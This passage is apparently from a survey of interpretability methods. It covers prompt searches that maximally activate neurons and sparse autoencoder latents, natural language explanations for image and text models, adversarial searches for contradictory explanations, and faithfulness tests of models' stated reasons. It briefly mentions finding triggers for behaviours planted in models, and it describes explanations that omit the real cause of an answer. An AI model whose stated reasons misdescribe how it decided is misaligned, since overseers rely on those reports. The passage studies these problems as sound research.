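The weights add up to 1, and the temperature T controls how evenly they are spread. For two tokens with scores of 2 and 1, the weights are 73% and 27% at T = 1, but 99.995% and 0.005% at T = 0.1. The program adjusts the scores along the gradient of the neuron's activation and slowly lowers the temperature, so that the mixture narrows to a single token.

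Each search began with one of the ten sentences that activated the neuron most in a large collection of texts. The program could change the words, so it should have been able to raise the activation further. One successful run raised it from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but turned the sentence into gibberish. Many other runs ended with a lower activation than they started with. The results were still unreliable when the program could change only one word.

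Bäuerle and Wexler let only one word change, so they could try every token in the vocabulary and see what the search had missed. In one sentence, "hands" activated the neuron more than any other token, but it had a very low weight in the mixture. As the temperature fell, the search could no longer return to "hands", and the only options left were the word pieces "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron much. Evidently, a token can have a very different effect in a mixture than it has alone.

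Another neuron was highly active for "for" but barely active for the tokens with the most similar embeddings. None of the neighbours examined was among the neuron's 30 most activating words. A gradient can lead to the right token only if the activation rises on the way there, and here it probably rose only very close to "for".

Reconstructing a whole layer worked better than activating a single neuron. The researchers ran a sentence through BERT, saved all the activations of one layer, and searched for an input that reproduced them, starting from a random sentence. This was easiest for early layers. For later layers, the search returned related words in place of some originals, such as "venues" for "sites" and "interests" for "duties". Whole layers probably worked better because a layer of BERT has 768 activations for every token, which gives the search information about each position, whereas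 a single neuron provides only one number to aim for.

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, removed the requirement that the search end at a real token. They let the search give tokens any weights, then looked for the words closest to the resulting vector. For 924 randomly chosen neurons, these vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the most activating word in BERT's vocabulary. But the vectors did not resemble any word. Their average cosine similarity to the closest word was 0.124, while "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit".

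Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons do not encode words. They also call word-based interpretations unfaithful, because real words reach only about 3% of the possible activation. This second conclusion seems too strong. BERT never receives the vectors that produce much higher activations in normal use, so they may be no more informative about a neuron's usual role than the noise that fools an image classifier. The researchers themselves mention that the vectors may be adversarial. Their caution about single neurons is still reasonable, and there is similar evidence from image models, where one neuron responded to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies.

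The method did better with groups of neurons. For each of 100 words, the researchers selected the neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's highest activation for any word, and searched for a vector that activated the whole group. The word closest to the resulting vector was never the original with 10 neurons, but it was the original 67% of the time with 250 neurons and 65% with 450. So the search can recover a word when the target specifies it well enough. The result is weaker evidence that BERT stores words in groups of that size, because the researchers used the words to choose the neurons.

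### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, gave up mixtures and searched among real tokens. Their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), looks for a prompt t with a high value of

L = f(t) − λ × C(t)

Here f(t) is the activation and C(t) is the prompt's cross-entropy (the logarithm of its perplexity), which is lower for more fluent text. The weight λ determines how much fluency counts.

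Two prompts that the algorithm found for the same neuron show the effect of λ. One contains "the previous price (ie example, if" and has an activation of 6.71 and a cross-entropy of 3.81. The other contains "Thedate*KKril%). example," and has an activation of 10.16 and a cross-entropy of 8.16. L is higher for the garbled prompt when λ = 0.5 (6.1 versus 4.8) and higher for the more readable one when λ = 1 (2.9 versus 2.0).

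The best λ varies from neuron to neuron, so EPO uses eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens each.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible token swap, as in HotFlip, and list the 512 most promising tokens for each position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, and in each copy replace one token with a token from the list.
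4. Run the model on all 256 new prompts, and for each λ keep the prompt with the highest L. The same prompt can win for several values of λ.
5. Every 30 rounds, pick a λ at random, keep only the best prompt for that value, and continue from there.

After 300 rounds, the user has a range of prompts, from fluent ones with low activations to garbled ones with high activations. Step 5 includes restarts because a search that changes one token at a time easily gets stuck. If a word consists of two tokens, for example, replacing either one alone may make the prompt worse even though replacing both would improve it. A run takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

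Thompson and colleagues studied one neuron of the language model Pythia-12B in detail. The prompts that activated it most contained phrases such as "for example", "i.e." and "eg", the Spanish "ejemplo", or misspellings such as "exmaple". Unusual combinations such as "ie for example" also activated it strongly, which suggests that each phrase adds to the activation. At a cross-entropy of 4, which is typical of ordinary text, the generated prompts had activations 1 to 1.5 higher than those of the most strongly activating passages in 500 million tokens of text.

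But the results varied a lot. Over 60 runs from different random prompts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 counting only prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. The neuron is specific to examples only at activations above about 5, and many unrelated prompts produce lower ones. Someone who ran the search once and got 2.4 could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about what the neuron detects.

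### Sparse autoencoder latents

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so each feature corresponds to a combination of neurons, or a direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to find these directions. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) gives a standard form:

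z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ |z_i|

The list x contains the model's activations at one layer for one token, and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The numbers in z are called latents. There are usually many more latents than numbers in x, and the function σ keeps them from being negative. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to reduce the loss. The last term of the loss penalises active latents, so only a few are active at a time. Each latent has its own direction, a column of W_dec, and ideally corresponds to one recognisable feature.

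De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a sparse autoencoder on Qwen3.6-27B, a language model with 27 billion weights. The autoencoder represents 5,120 activations with 131,072 latents. It keeps only the most active latents, about 64 for a typical token, instead of using the sparsity penalty. Its reconstruction accounts for 70% of the variation in the activations, so studying only the latents would miss the rest. Finding what activates a latent also doesn't show whether the latent affects the model's answers.

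*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 715 tasks for comparing methods that generate or alter text. In 205 tasks, the method has to write text that activates a given latent. In another 500, it has to rewrite one sentence of a story to make a different word more likely later. In the remaining ten, it has to find the trigger for a behaviour that researchers have planted in a model, and the tested methods mostly failed at these.

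They also developed two extensions of EPO. EPO-Assist periodically shows the current prompts to GPT-4o, which writes more natural variations for the search to continue from. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens with the highest activations and some random ones, and has another language model rewrite the rest. For comparison, they ran greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an older search that is equivalent to EPO with a single prompt and no fluency term. They also had GPT-4o write text directly from a description of the latent and its strongest corpus examples.

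The table shows results for latents of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. It includes only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, which Graham and colleagues consider the range of human writing. An activation of 1 matches the strongest example in the corpus.

| Method | Average activation | Latents on which it beat the corpus examples |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 3.11 | 95% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 95% |
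| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 97% |
| GCG | 2.11 | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 17% |

GPT-4o did much better on the stories, beating EPO 87.5% of the time. A writer who knows the desired word can usually think of a sentence that leads to it, but guessing what activates a latent is hard without measuring the activation.

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) used a larger set of 486 latents from six layers of the same model, chosen to vary in how often they are active, how many different tokens activate them, and whether the activation is concentrated on one token or spread over a passage. The method first builds prompts by adding likely tokens and keeping the best results. It then alternates between token swaps based on the gradient and token swaps based on the language model's predictions. It keeps three groups of prompts separate so that variations of one early success cannot replace all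 the others.

ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the latents, higher than EPO on 78.6%, and higher than BEAST on 84.0%. BEAST, which only adds likely tokens, did worse than GCG in early layers and better in late ones, which may be why combining the two approaches works well.

Cardoso and colleagues also examined why GCG fails. They generated new token swaps from prompts that GCG had already visited and recorded which ones raised the activation. Among the swaps GCG proposed, those with the best gradient estimates were hardly more likely than the others to raise the activation, though they tended to raise it more when they did. Many helpful swaps had poor estimates. The results also depended heavily on luck, since repeated runs from the same prompt typically ended with activations that differed by 20% of the strongest corpus example's activation.

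The two studies seem to disagree about the older methods. EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of the latents in ContextBench but on only 36.8% in the ADAPT study. Most of the difference probably comes from the scoring. ContextBench excludes texts with a cross-entropy above 9, which rules out most of GCG's output, whereas the ADAPT study compares activations regardless of fluency. The ADAPT study also runs GCG on six prompts independently and uses the best result, while much of EPO's search goes to similar prompts that differ in fluency.

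### Does the text need to be fluent?

Thompson and colleagues built fluency into the search because nearly all sequences of tokens are gibberish, so a search that ignores fluency will almost always produce it. Graham and colleagues add that fluent text is more likely to occur when people use the model, and more likely to reveal patterns that hold for other inputs. To check that cross-entropy measures fluency, they had five people rate the fluency of 80 texts. The ratings closely matched the ranking by cross-entropy, with a rank correlation of 0.94. This shows that cross-entropy measures fluency, but not that fluent texts are better explanations.

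Cardoso and colleagues tested the latter. Three raters, one of them an author of the paper, scored prompts for 60 latents from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the examples). For each latent, they saw a description, the strongest corpus examples, and three prompts in random order: one from GCG, one from GCG with a fluency penalty of λ = 1, and one from ADAPT. The penalty did not significantly change the scores, but ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than GCG's. For GCG without the penalty, the correlation between activation and score was 0.645, and almost all the prompts that activated a latent more strongly than its strongest corpus example were interpretable. In a separate test, stronger fluency penalties led to lower activations.

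Their explanation is that a latent is already a specific target, so a prompt that activates it strongly has to contain the right pattern, whatever surrounds it. For example, the task in one ContextBench story was to make "rash" a likelier description of a politician's healthcare plan than "sound". EPO produced a nonsensical sentence containing "shingles" and "fever", which clearly relied on the medical meaning of "rash".

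However, the raters already knew what each latent was supposed to detect, so they only had to recognise a pattern. Fluency might help much more if they had to discover the pattern in ten tokens of mixed fragments. The test also covered only one penalty weight with one search method, and ADAPT itself applies a fluency penalty late in the search. A more informative test would show people only the prompts and ask them to predict which new texts activate the latent. Fluency also matters because a garbled prompt can reveal the pattern without showing whether the latent is ever that active in ordinary text.

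### Training a model to write the text

De Schamphelaere and colleagues train a language model to write the text, so they don't need a separate search for every target. They use a copy of Qwen3.6-27B and add the target direction to its activations at a placeholder token. They first train the copy on 8 million pairs of directions and matching texts. The copy then writes eight texts for each of many directions, and the original model processes them. The reward for a text is the highest cosine similarity between the direction and the original model's activations over the last 16 tokens. Training makes highly rewarded texts more likely.

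The reward includes a small penalty for length but none for poor fluency. Even so, a different language model assigned the generated text a slightly higher probability than the ordinary passages whose activations it was meant to reproduce. The text is presumably fluent because training started from a model that already writes well. The researchers have not tested whether it would stay fluent after much longer training.

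In one test, the targets were the activations of 486 passages held out of the writer's training. The best of eight generated texts had an average similarity of 0.82 to the target, compared with 0.57 for the best match in a corpus of 10 million tokens. On 64 of these targets, GCG and EPO reached 0.39 and 0.40, well below the corpus search. They also took 82 and 280 times as much computing time as generating 64 texts with the trained writer, not counting the time to train it.

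EPO did much worse here than in ContextBench, probably because the target was different. A whole-layer activation reflects everything about a passage, so a similar passage from a corpus will come close to it, whereas a single latent may depend on just one word. Thompson and colleagues had seen a milder version of this with random directions. EPO's best prompts aligned with those directions more closely than anything in 100 million tokens of text, but when they counted only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the corpus did slightly better.

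The trained writer did less well on latents. When it wrote eight texts for each of 512 latents, at least one text activated the latent in 89% of cases, but the best text activated it more strongly than any corpus passage did in only 31%. For 6.5% of the latents, not even one of 64 texts activated the latent. The failure rate was 0.1% for latents that represent a topic and 29% for latents that depend on layout, such as those for lists and tables. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that a direction may not contain enough information about the context in which such a latent is active.

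### Generated text and corpus examples

Searching a corpus takes a lot of compute, but one pass can record the passages that activate each latent most strongly. ADAPT takes about 80 seconds per latent, so covering all 16,384 latents of one Gemma autoencoder would take 15 days on a single graphics processor. Generating text takes less compute than searching when someone wants to study only a few latents, or a direction that nobody had identified when the corpus was searched.

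A corpus also limits what researchers can find. "Exmaple" is so rare that they would have to scan a great deal of text to learn that it activates the neuron for examples, and "ie for example" may not occur at all. But corpus passages are more varied than generated texts, and they can show what produces moderate activations as well as the highest ones. By a measure that counts near-duplicates as one, De Schamphelaere and colleagues' writer produced 2.2 distinct texts out of eight, compared with 2.9 for corpus passages. When a language model described latents from the generated texts, its descriptions matched 38% of the new passages that activated the latent, compared with 71% when it worked from corpus passages.

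The strongest argument for generated text is that features often occur together in a corpus. If every passage about a topic is in French, the passages can't show whether a latent responds to the topic or to the language. Baeumel and colleagues describe earlier work on BERT in which the sentences that most activated a neuron seemed to share one concept in one collection of texts and an unrelated concept in another. In ContextBench, the corpus examples for one latent suggested that it detected recent celebrities, but EPO found higher activations with famous people from the past. Another latent had a misleading published description, and EPO's prompts showed that it responded mostly to the number "1". *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a latent with the published description "web development instructions". Texts written to fit that description did not activate the latent, which responds to material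 about the programming language Dart.

Methods that keep the text natural can bring these correlations back, much as diffusion models and text editors do with counterfactuals. It would help to check prompts as Thompson and colleagues did, by replacing each token in turn with 32 alternatives and measuring how far the activation falls. If every alternative lowers it sharply, the exact token matters, and if none does, the token is probably there only for fluency. A 12-token prompt takes 384 runs of the model. The check works equally well on a passage from a corpus.

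## Explanations in words, first for images and then for text

A natural language explanation puts into words a pattern that readers would otherwise have to describe themselves from an edited review or a prompt that activates a latent. An early neural system generated such explanations for why a photographed bird belonged to a particular species.

### Justifying the classification of birds

In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) distinguish introspective explanations from justifications. An introspective explanation describes how a network arrived at its output, for example that it classified a photograph as a western grebe because a certain filter was highly active. A justification describes visible evidence that fits the output, such as the grebe's red eyes. They built a system that gives justifications because people who know little about neural networks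 can use them. A good justification can still be unfaithful to how the network reached its output, since the network may have ignored the eyes.

A classifier that is 84% accurate first assigns the photograph to one of 200 species. A text generator then receives the species and a numerical summary of the image, and writes a sentence. The data consist of 11,788 photographs with five human descriptions each. The people who wrote them were describing the birds, not explaining how to identify them, so the generator needed another incentive to mention distinguishing features. Training minimises

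loss = −Σ log p(next word | earlier words, image, species) − λ × p(species | sentence)

The first term is small when the generator gives a high probability to the words of the human descriptions. For the second term, the generator writes its own sentence, and a separate text classifier estimates the probability of the correct species from that sentence alone. "A white bird with grey wings" gets a low score because it fits many species.

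Two experienced bird watchers ranked sentences from five versions of the system for 91 photographs. The full version had the best average rank, 2.78. A version that received only the species came second with 2.92, even though it wrote the same sentence for every photograph of that species. A version that received only the photograph averaged 3.11. With two raters and such small differences, the order is uncertain, but a generator can evidently write a respectable explanation without the photograph. When the researchers supplied the false label "painted bunting" with a photograph of a cliff swallow, the sentence mentioned colours that the bird did not have.

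In *Grounding Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) tried to catch such errors by checking sentences against the image. Their generator writes 100 candidate sentences, and a program splits each into phrases such as "red beak". One network finds the region of the image that best fits each phrase, and another scores how well the phrases and regions match. The researchers trained the scoring network partly on false sentences, which they made by changing details like "red head" to "black head". The system outputs the highest-scoring sentence that is fluent enough.

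Crowd workers compared the phrases with 2,000 photographs. The share of sentences without a wrong phrase rose from 52% to 62% (the paper also gives slightly lower figures), so more than a third of the sentences still mentioned something that wasn't there. In one failure, the system described a bird's beak as red when the beak was black and held a red fruit.

### Answering a question and giving reasons

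The bird descriptions were a substitute for real explanations, which Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) used instead in *Multimodal Explanations*. They collected 41,817 explanations for questions about photographs and 54,090 for photographs of people doing something. For the second set, annotators completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing [activity] because".

Their system first answers a question about an image. A second component then receives the image, the question and the answer, marks a region of the image as evidence, and writes a sentence explaining the answer. When asked whether a meal was healthy, the system answered "no" for one photograph, mentioning a hot dog and toppings, and "yes" for another, mentioning vegetables. Judges considered 45% of its explanations for questions, and 38% of those for activities, at least as good as the ones written by people.

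The system divides the image into 14 by 14 squares, and its answering and explaining components each assign their own attention weights to them. Park and colleagues compared both sets of weights with regions that people had marked as evidence. The correlation for the explaining component was 0.39 on activities and 0.34 on questions, compared with 0.01 and 0.22 for the answering component. The researchers conclude that learning to explain improves the pointing. But the system also seems to have pointed to evidence it had not used to answer, especially for activities. Attention weights are only a rough guide to what a network uses, though an earlier version of the paper, *Attentive Explanations* (2016), also notes that the model need not attend to the same evidence when it decides and when it justifies.

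Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022), in *NLX-GPT*, object that a separate explainer has no connection to the reasoning behind the answer. They instead use a single network, made of an image encoder and a small version of GPT-2, to both answer and explain. It generates one string of the form "the answer is … because …" (*The Illusion of Competence*, 2024). People rated its explanations of correct answers to questions at 83 out of 100, compared with 72 for the best earlier system. It was also much faster.

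Sammani and colleagues call these explanations intrinsic to the model's reasoning. That is possible, because the same activations in the shared network can shape both the answer and the explanation. But training rewards the network only for reproducing the words people wrote. The researchers also point out that if a user inserts another model's answer after the question, the network will explain that answer. It can therefore justify an answer it didn't produce, just as a separate explainer does.

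### Selecting passages from a text

With text, a system can also give a reason by selecting part of the input. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. A selector reads a review and decides for each word whether to keep it. A predictor sees only the words that the selector kept, and estimates the rating. Training minimises

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ_1 × (number of words kept) + λ_2 × (number of switches)

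A switch is any point where a kept word stands next to a dropped one. The researchers set λ_2, the penalty for each switch, to twice λ_1, the penalty for each kept word. Keeping five consecutive words in the middle of a review involves two switches, so the total penalty is 5λ_1 + 2 × 2λ_1 = 9λ_1. Keeping five scattered words involves ten switches, which raises the total to 25λ_1. The penalty on kept words therefore favours short selections, and the penalty on switches favours phrases.

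Nobody marks the right words in advance. Since the selection has no gradient, the program samples selections and makes those with a low loss more likely.

Lei and colleagues tested the method on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). For a beer with five stars for appearance, the selector kept "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". In 994 reviews, people had labelled which sentences were about which aspect. The selector kept 14% of the words for appearance, and 96% of those came from sentences about appearance. It kept 7% of the words each for smell and palate, and 95% and 80% of those came from the right sentences. For a network that ranked words by attention weights, the corresponding figures were 81%, 88% and 65%. The selector's results depended on the choice of training data. Beers that look good tend to taste good, so the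 researchers trained each model on reviews in which the ratings diverged.

Unlike the classifiers that LIME explains, the predictor is trained on fragments, so the dropped words certainly had no direct effect on it. However, the selector has read the whole review. It could learn to keep a comma in good reviews and a full stop in bad ones, and the predictor could learn to infer the rating from the punctuation. The training loss would then be low, but the selected passage would be meaningless. The high precision on beer reviews suggests that this did not happen there, but the formula does not rule it out. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) still uses a selector and a predictor, with similar penalties and newer training methods.

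### Written explanations for pairs of sentences

A selected passage cannot express a fact that is missing from the text. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, therefore collected written explanations for about 570,000 pairs of sentences. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and is labeled "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise and "contradiction" or "neutral" otherwise. In one pair, two doctors operate on a patient in the premise and on a man in the hypothesis. The label is neutral, and the explanation is "Not every patient is a man." The annotators first highlighted the words that mattered and then wrote a sentence using them, as Kumar and Talukdar (2020) describe in *NILE*.

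Camburu and colleagues' best model for generating explanations reverses the order Park and colleagues used. Its first network reads both sentences and writes an explanation, and a second network predicts the label from the explanation alone. The second network is 96.8% accurate. As with the selector and predictor, the label depends only on the stated reason, but why the first network wrote that reason remains unexplained.

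It is hard to measure how many explanations are correct, because two explanations can both be right without sharing any words. According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), researchers usually compare 50 to 100 explanations by hand. Kayser, Camburu and colleagues (2021) report in *e-ViL* that even the human explanations in e-SNLI have an error rate of 9.6%. In *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate whether each explanation from later models justified the answer, from 0 (no) to 1 (yes). The average was 0.80 for Kumar and Talukdar's model and 0.76 for WT5, a version of T5 trained to explain its answers.

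### Checking statements about images and about texts

A generator that explains an image in words can't copy pixels into a sentence, so it has to name something the reader can look for in the image. When the input is also text, the generator can copy it, restate the label, or continue with a common phrase, and the resulting explanation may be true whatever the model based its decision on.

The hot dog example fits this argument fairly well. Anyone can see whether the photograph contains a hot dog. If it does, some part of the system probably detected it, although the system's answer may have depended on something else.

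In one e-SNLI example, the premise describes a mother standing in a kitchen holding a small baby, and the hypothesis is that a mother is holding a small baby. The human explanation repeats both statements almost word for word and joins them with "is the same as". It is true and agrees with the input, but a program could produce an explanation of this form for any pair labelled "entailment" by inserting the two sentences into a template. The agreement therefore gives no information about how a model chose the label. Kumar and Talukdar drop training examples whose explanation contains the entire premise or hypothesis, but a slightly reworded copy like this one would pass this filter.

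Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, found that annotators often used such frames. They wrote "X implies Y" for entailment, "Just because X, doesn't mean Y" for neutral pairs, and "One cannot X and Y simultaneously" for contradictions, so the form of the sentence alone often reveals the label. All but 2.6% of the explanations that the 2018 model generated for the test set fitted a frame of this kind or contained a negation.

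Image explainers rely on language habits too. Kayser and colleagues give the example of the answer "surfing", explained by "because she is riding a wave on a surfboard". A system could guess this explanation from the answer without seeing the picture, which might show a dog on the surfboard. They also compared four systems, and one that received only a list of detected objects got better ratings on average than two that received much richer image features. Sammani and colleagues list an even more limited explainer, called "QA-only", that apparently saw just the question and answer. Its explanations overlapped with human ones about as much as the object-list system's did (18.6 and 19.2 on one measure, compared with 23.1 for their own system). Park and colleagues' system had to explain why a photograph of a different place contradicted the hypothesis that people were flying kites at the beach.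 It wrote "People cannot be flying and flying at the same time", which fills the e-SNLI template with the same word twice.

Kayser and colleagues also came close to testing the effect of changing the medium. The premises in e-SNLI are captions of photographs, so they replaced each caption with its photograph and kept the written explanation. In a sample of 535 pairs, 35% of the explanations for entailment were bad after the change. Wrong labels accounted for about 10 percentage points of this, and an earlier check had found errors in 20% of the entailment explanations even with the original text. Different people made these judgements, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the move to images probably made only a modest share of the explanations bad.

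The clearest cases were explanations that used words like "synonym" or "rephrasing", which make no sense for a photograph. One example was that "child" is a synonym for "young girl". A filter for such words removed 4.6% of the pairs. The share may be higher for other kinds of text, because people explaining a caption can picture the scene, whereas a contract or a book review often describes nothing visible.

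Explanations of images and text therefore differ in degree. Invented evidence is easy to notice with an image, and judges marked between 16% and 25% of the four systems' explanations as untrue to the image. With text, a generator can avoid this kind of error by repeating its input. In both cases, a true statement about the input does not show that the model's answer depended on what the statement describes.

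### Finding contradictory explanations

Explanations can also be compared with each other. If a model gives contradictory explanations for the same photograph or premise, we can tell that something has gone wrong without knowing the model's real reasons. Camburu and colleagues (2019) search for such pairs automatically. Their search is an attack on an explanation, but the altered input only has to be realistic and doesn't have to resemble the original.

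1. Train a reverse model that receives a premise and an explanation and writes a hypothesis that could have led to that explanation.
2. Run the model under attack on a premise and hypothesis, and record its explanation.
3. Write statements that contradict the explanation, either by deleting "not" or by moving its content into the frame for another label. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
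4. Give each of these statements to the reverse model, together with the original premise, to get a new hypothesis.
5. Run the model under attack on the premise and the new hypothesis. The attack succeeds if the new explanation exactly matches one of the contradictory statements.

One premise describes a man snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the 2018 model predicted entailment and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." For "The guy is outside", it predicted contradiction and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

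From 9,824 test pairs, the attack found 1,044 pairs of contradictory explanations, 540 of them distinct. The researchers read 100 of these and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic, which suggests about 443 realistic pairs, or 4.5% of the test set. The true number is probably higher, because step 5 requires an exact match and the attack therefore misses contradictions that are worded differently. The researchers also looked for contradictions by hand in three experiments and found none, so a developer who reads a few dozen explanations could easily conclude that a model is consistent.

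Jang and colleagues replaced the handwritten frames with more general rules. Their program adds or removes a negation, replaces an adjective or adverb with its opposite, or replaces the last noun with an unrelated one. The opposites and unrelated nouns come from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. The table compares how the two attacks perform against WT5 on the e-SNLI test set, after an adjustment for unnatural hypotheses.

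| | Camburu and colleagues | Jang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory statements tried | 24 million | 88,000 |
| Contradictions found | 384 | 1,494 |
| Test pairs with at least one contradiction | 2.2% | 12.9% |
| Time | 10 days | 40 minutes |

In one case, WT5's explanation for the hypothesis "A man is on a motorbike" was that a dirt bike is a motorbike, but its explanation for "The man is riding a motorbike" was that a dirt bike is not a motorbike.

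People's ratings did not reliably predict how often a model contradicted itself. On commonsense questions, WT5 got better ratings than an older model, CAGE (0.55 versus 0.43), but contradicted itself on more questions (0.95% versus 0.42%). On e-SNLI, the better-rated model also contradicted itself less often. Jang and colleagues then added relevant facts from ConceptNet to the input, such as that a dirt bike is a motorcycle. This removed the contradiction about the dirt bike, but WT5's overall contradiction rate fell only from 12.9% to 11.5%.

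*Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* (Yeh, Wu and colleagues, 2025) returns to questions about photographs, where an attacker can alter either the words or the picture. They attacked small models based on the same version of GPT-2 that Sammani and colleagues used. In one attack, they replaced words in the question with synonyms and kept the new question if its embedding was similar enough to the original's. When asked why a woman on skis was "wearing" goggles, a model answered that they protected her eyes, but when "wearing" was changed to "using", it answered that she was taking photographs, and mentioned a camera.

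Their other attack uses a diffusion model to erase an object that the explanation mentions but the question and answer do not. For example, they erased a table from a photograph when the question was about the type of event. On one data set, the overlap between the models' explanations and the human ones fell to 43.0 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with about 47 for two earlier attacks on image features.

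This result is hard to interpret because an accurate explanation should stop mentioning the table once it is gone, which should lower its overlap with the old human explanation. Overlap is also a poor substitute for human judgement. When Kayser and colleagues compared ten such measures with people's ratings of 3,566 explanations, the highest correlation was 0.29. Changing only the question gives a clearer test, because two contradictory statements about an unchanged photograph can't both be true.

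### What a contradiction proves

Camburu and colleagues point out that a contradiction between explanations proves a fault in the model's decisions, its explanations or both, but doesn't show which. They imagine a model that is asked whether a photograph contains an animal and answers "yes" because there is a dog. Asked whether the same photograph shows a husky, it answers "no" because there is no dog. At least one explanation misdescribes the photograph. But the model may have detected the dog while processing the first question and missed it while processing the second, in which case both explanations faithfully report its reasons and the decision is at fault. Or the model may have decided sensibly both times and described its reasons wrongly.

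How the model works can narrow this down. The 2018 model predicts its label from the explanation alone, so "Snowboarding is not done outside" very likely led to the wrong label "contradiction". In that case the explanation is an accurate description of a bad step in the decision. In a system that answers first and explains afterwards, like Park and colleagues', the contradiction may come entirely from the explaining component, and the answers may be fine.

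A lack of contradictions proves even less. The version of the bird system that received only the species, not the photograph, wrote the same sentence for every downy woodpecker, so its explanations for that species could never contradict each other. Yet the sentence mentioned a red spot on the head that some of the birds did not have.

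## Whether a language model's stated reasons are its reasons

Checking for contradictions catches some false explanations, but a false explanation can also be consistent. With a heat map, researchers can delete a highlighted word from the input and see whether the model's answer changes. They can't test a written reason such as "Not every patient is a man" this way, because that sentence isn't in the input.

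As *SIFT* (2026) notes, nobody can directly observe whether a written explanation is faithful. Most tests therefore change something, measure the effect on the model, and check whether the explanation fits that effect.

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) separates two properties that these tests measure. Explanatory faithfulness means that the text correctly describes how the model reached its answer. Causal faithfulness also requires that the answer depend on the text, which is possible only if the model writes the text first. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer, called a chain of thought, can affect the answer and still leave out something important. For example, a hint might lead a model to write an argument for option B, and the argument might then lead it to choose B, without the model ever mentioning the hint.

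### Inserting a word that changes the answer

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) insert words into the input until the model's answer changes. A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the insertion. In one case, the premise describes a musician in a black suit, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral" and explained, "Not all men are tall." When the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit", the answer changed to "contradiction", but the explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the colour.

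The researchers inserted either random adjectives and adverbs or words generated by a T5 editor trained in much the same way as MiCE. Each source supplied four candidates for each of four positions. They tested four ways of training a small T5 model to answer and explain, on three data sets. For 31% to 59% of the test texts, at least one insertion changed the answer without appearing in the explanation.

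The search tries up to 32 insertions per text, and a single failure counts against the model, so this figure is not the share of explanations that are false. The inserted word may also have changed the model's prediction indirectly, by shifting its attention to other words. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the explanation should mention the word anyway.

Their second test builds a new input from the explanation. One model answered "neutral" for a pair of sentences and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers used the two halves of this explanation as a new premise and hypothesis, and the model answered "entailment", so the stated reason was not enough to produce the original answer. The original hypothesis also said that the people were about to enter their workplace, which may have been the real reason. The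 researchers could rebuild fewer than half of the e-SNLI inputs, because the explanation has to fit a known template with a full sentence in each half. In their other task, where the model picks which of two sentences violates common sense, they could always replace the sensible sentence with the explanation.

Siegel and colleagues point out that a model can pass the insertion test by repeating the entire input as its explanation, which will always contain the inserted word. The test also ignores large changes in probability that leave the top answer the same. A change from 49% to 51% can count as an effect, while a change from 1% to 49% does not. They instead measure the effect of an insertion as

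TVD = ½ × Σ |P(answer) − Q(answer)|

where P and Q are the model's probabilities before and after the insertion. With two possible answers, the first change gives 0.02 and the second 0.48. The faithfulness score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this effect and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. In one example, inserting "joyous" before "horses" had an effect of 0.7 on whether the horses were scrawny, and the explanation did mention that they were joyous.

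The table shows both measures for Llama 2 70B when it answered first and explained afterwards.

| Task | Answer-changing words missing from the explanation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Multiple-choice commonsense questions | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Finding the sentence that violates common sense | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The explanations of commonsense questions rank first on the original test but last by the correlation. They repeated much of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not those words mattered.

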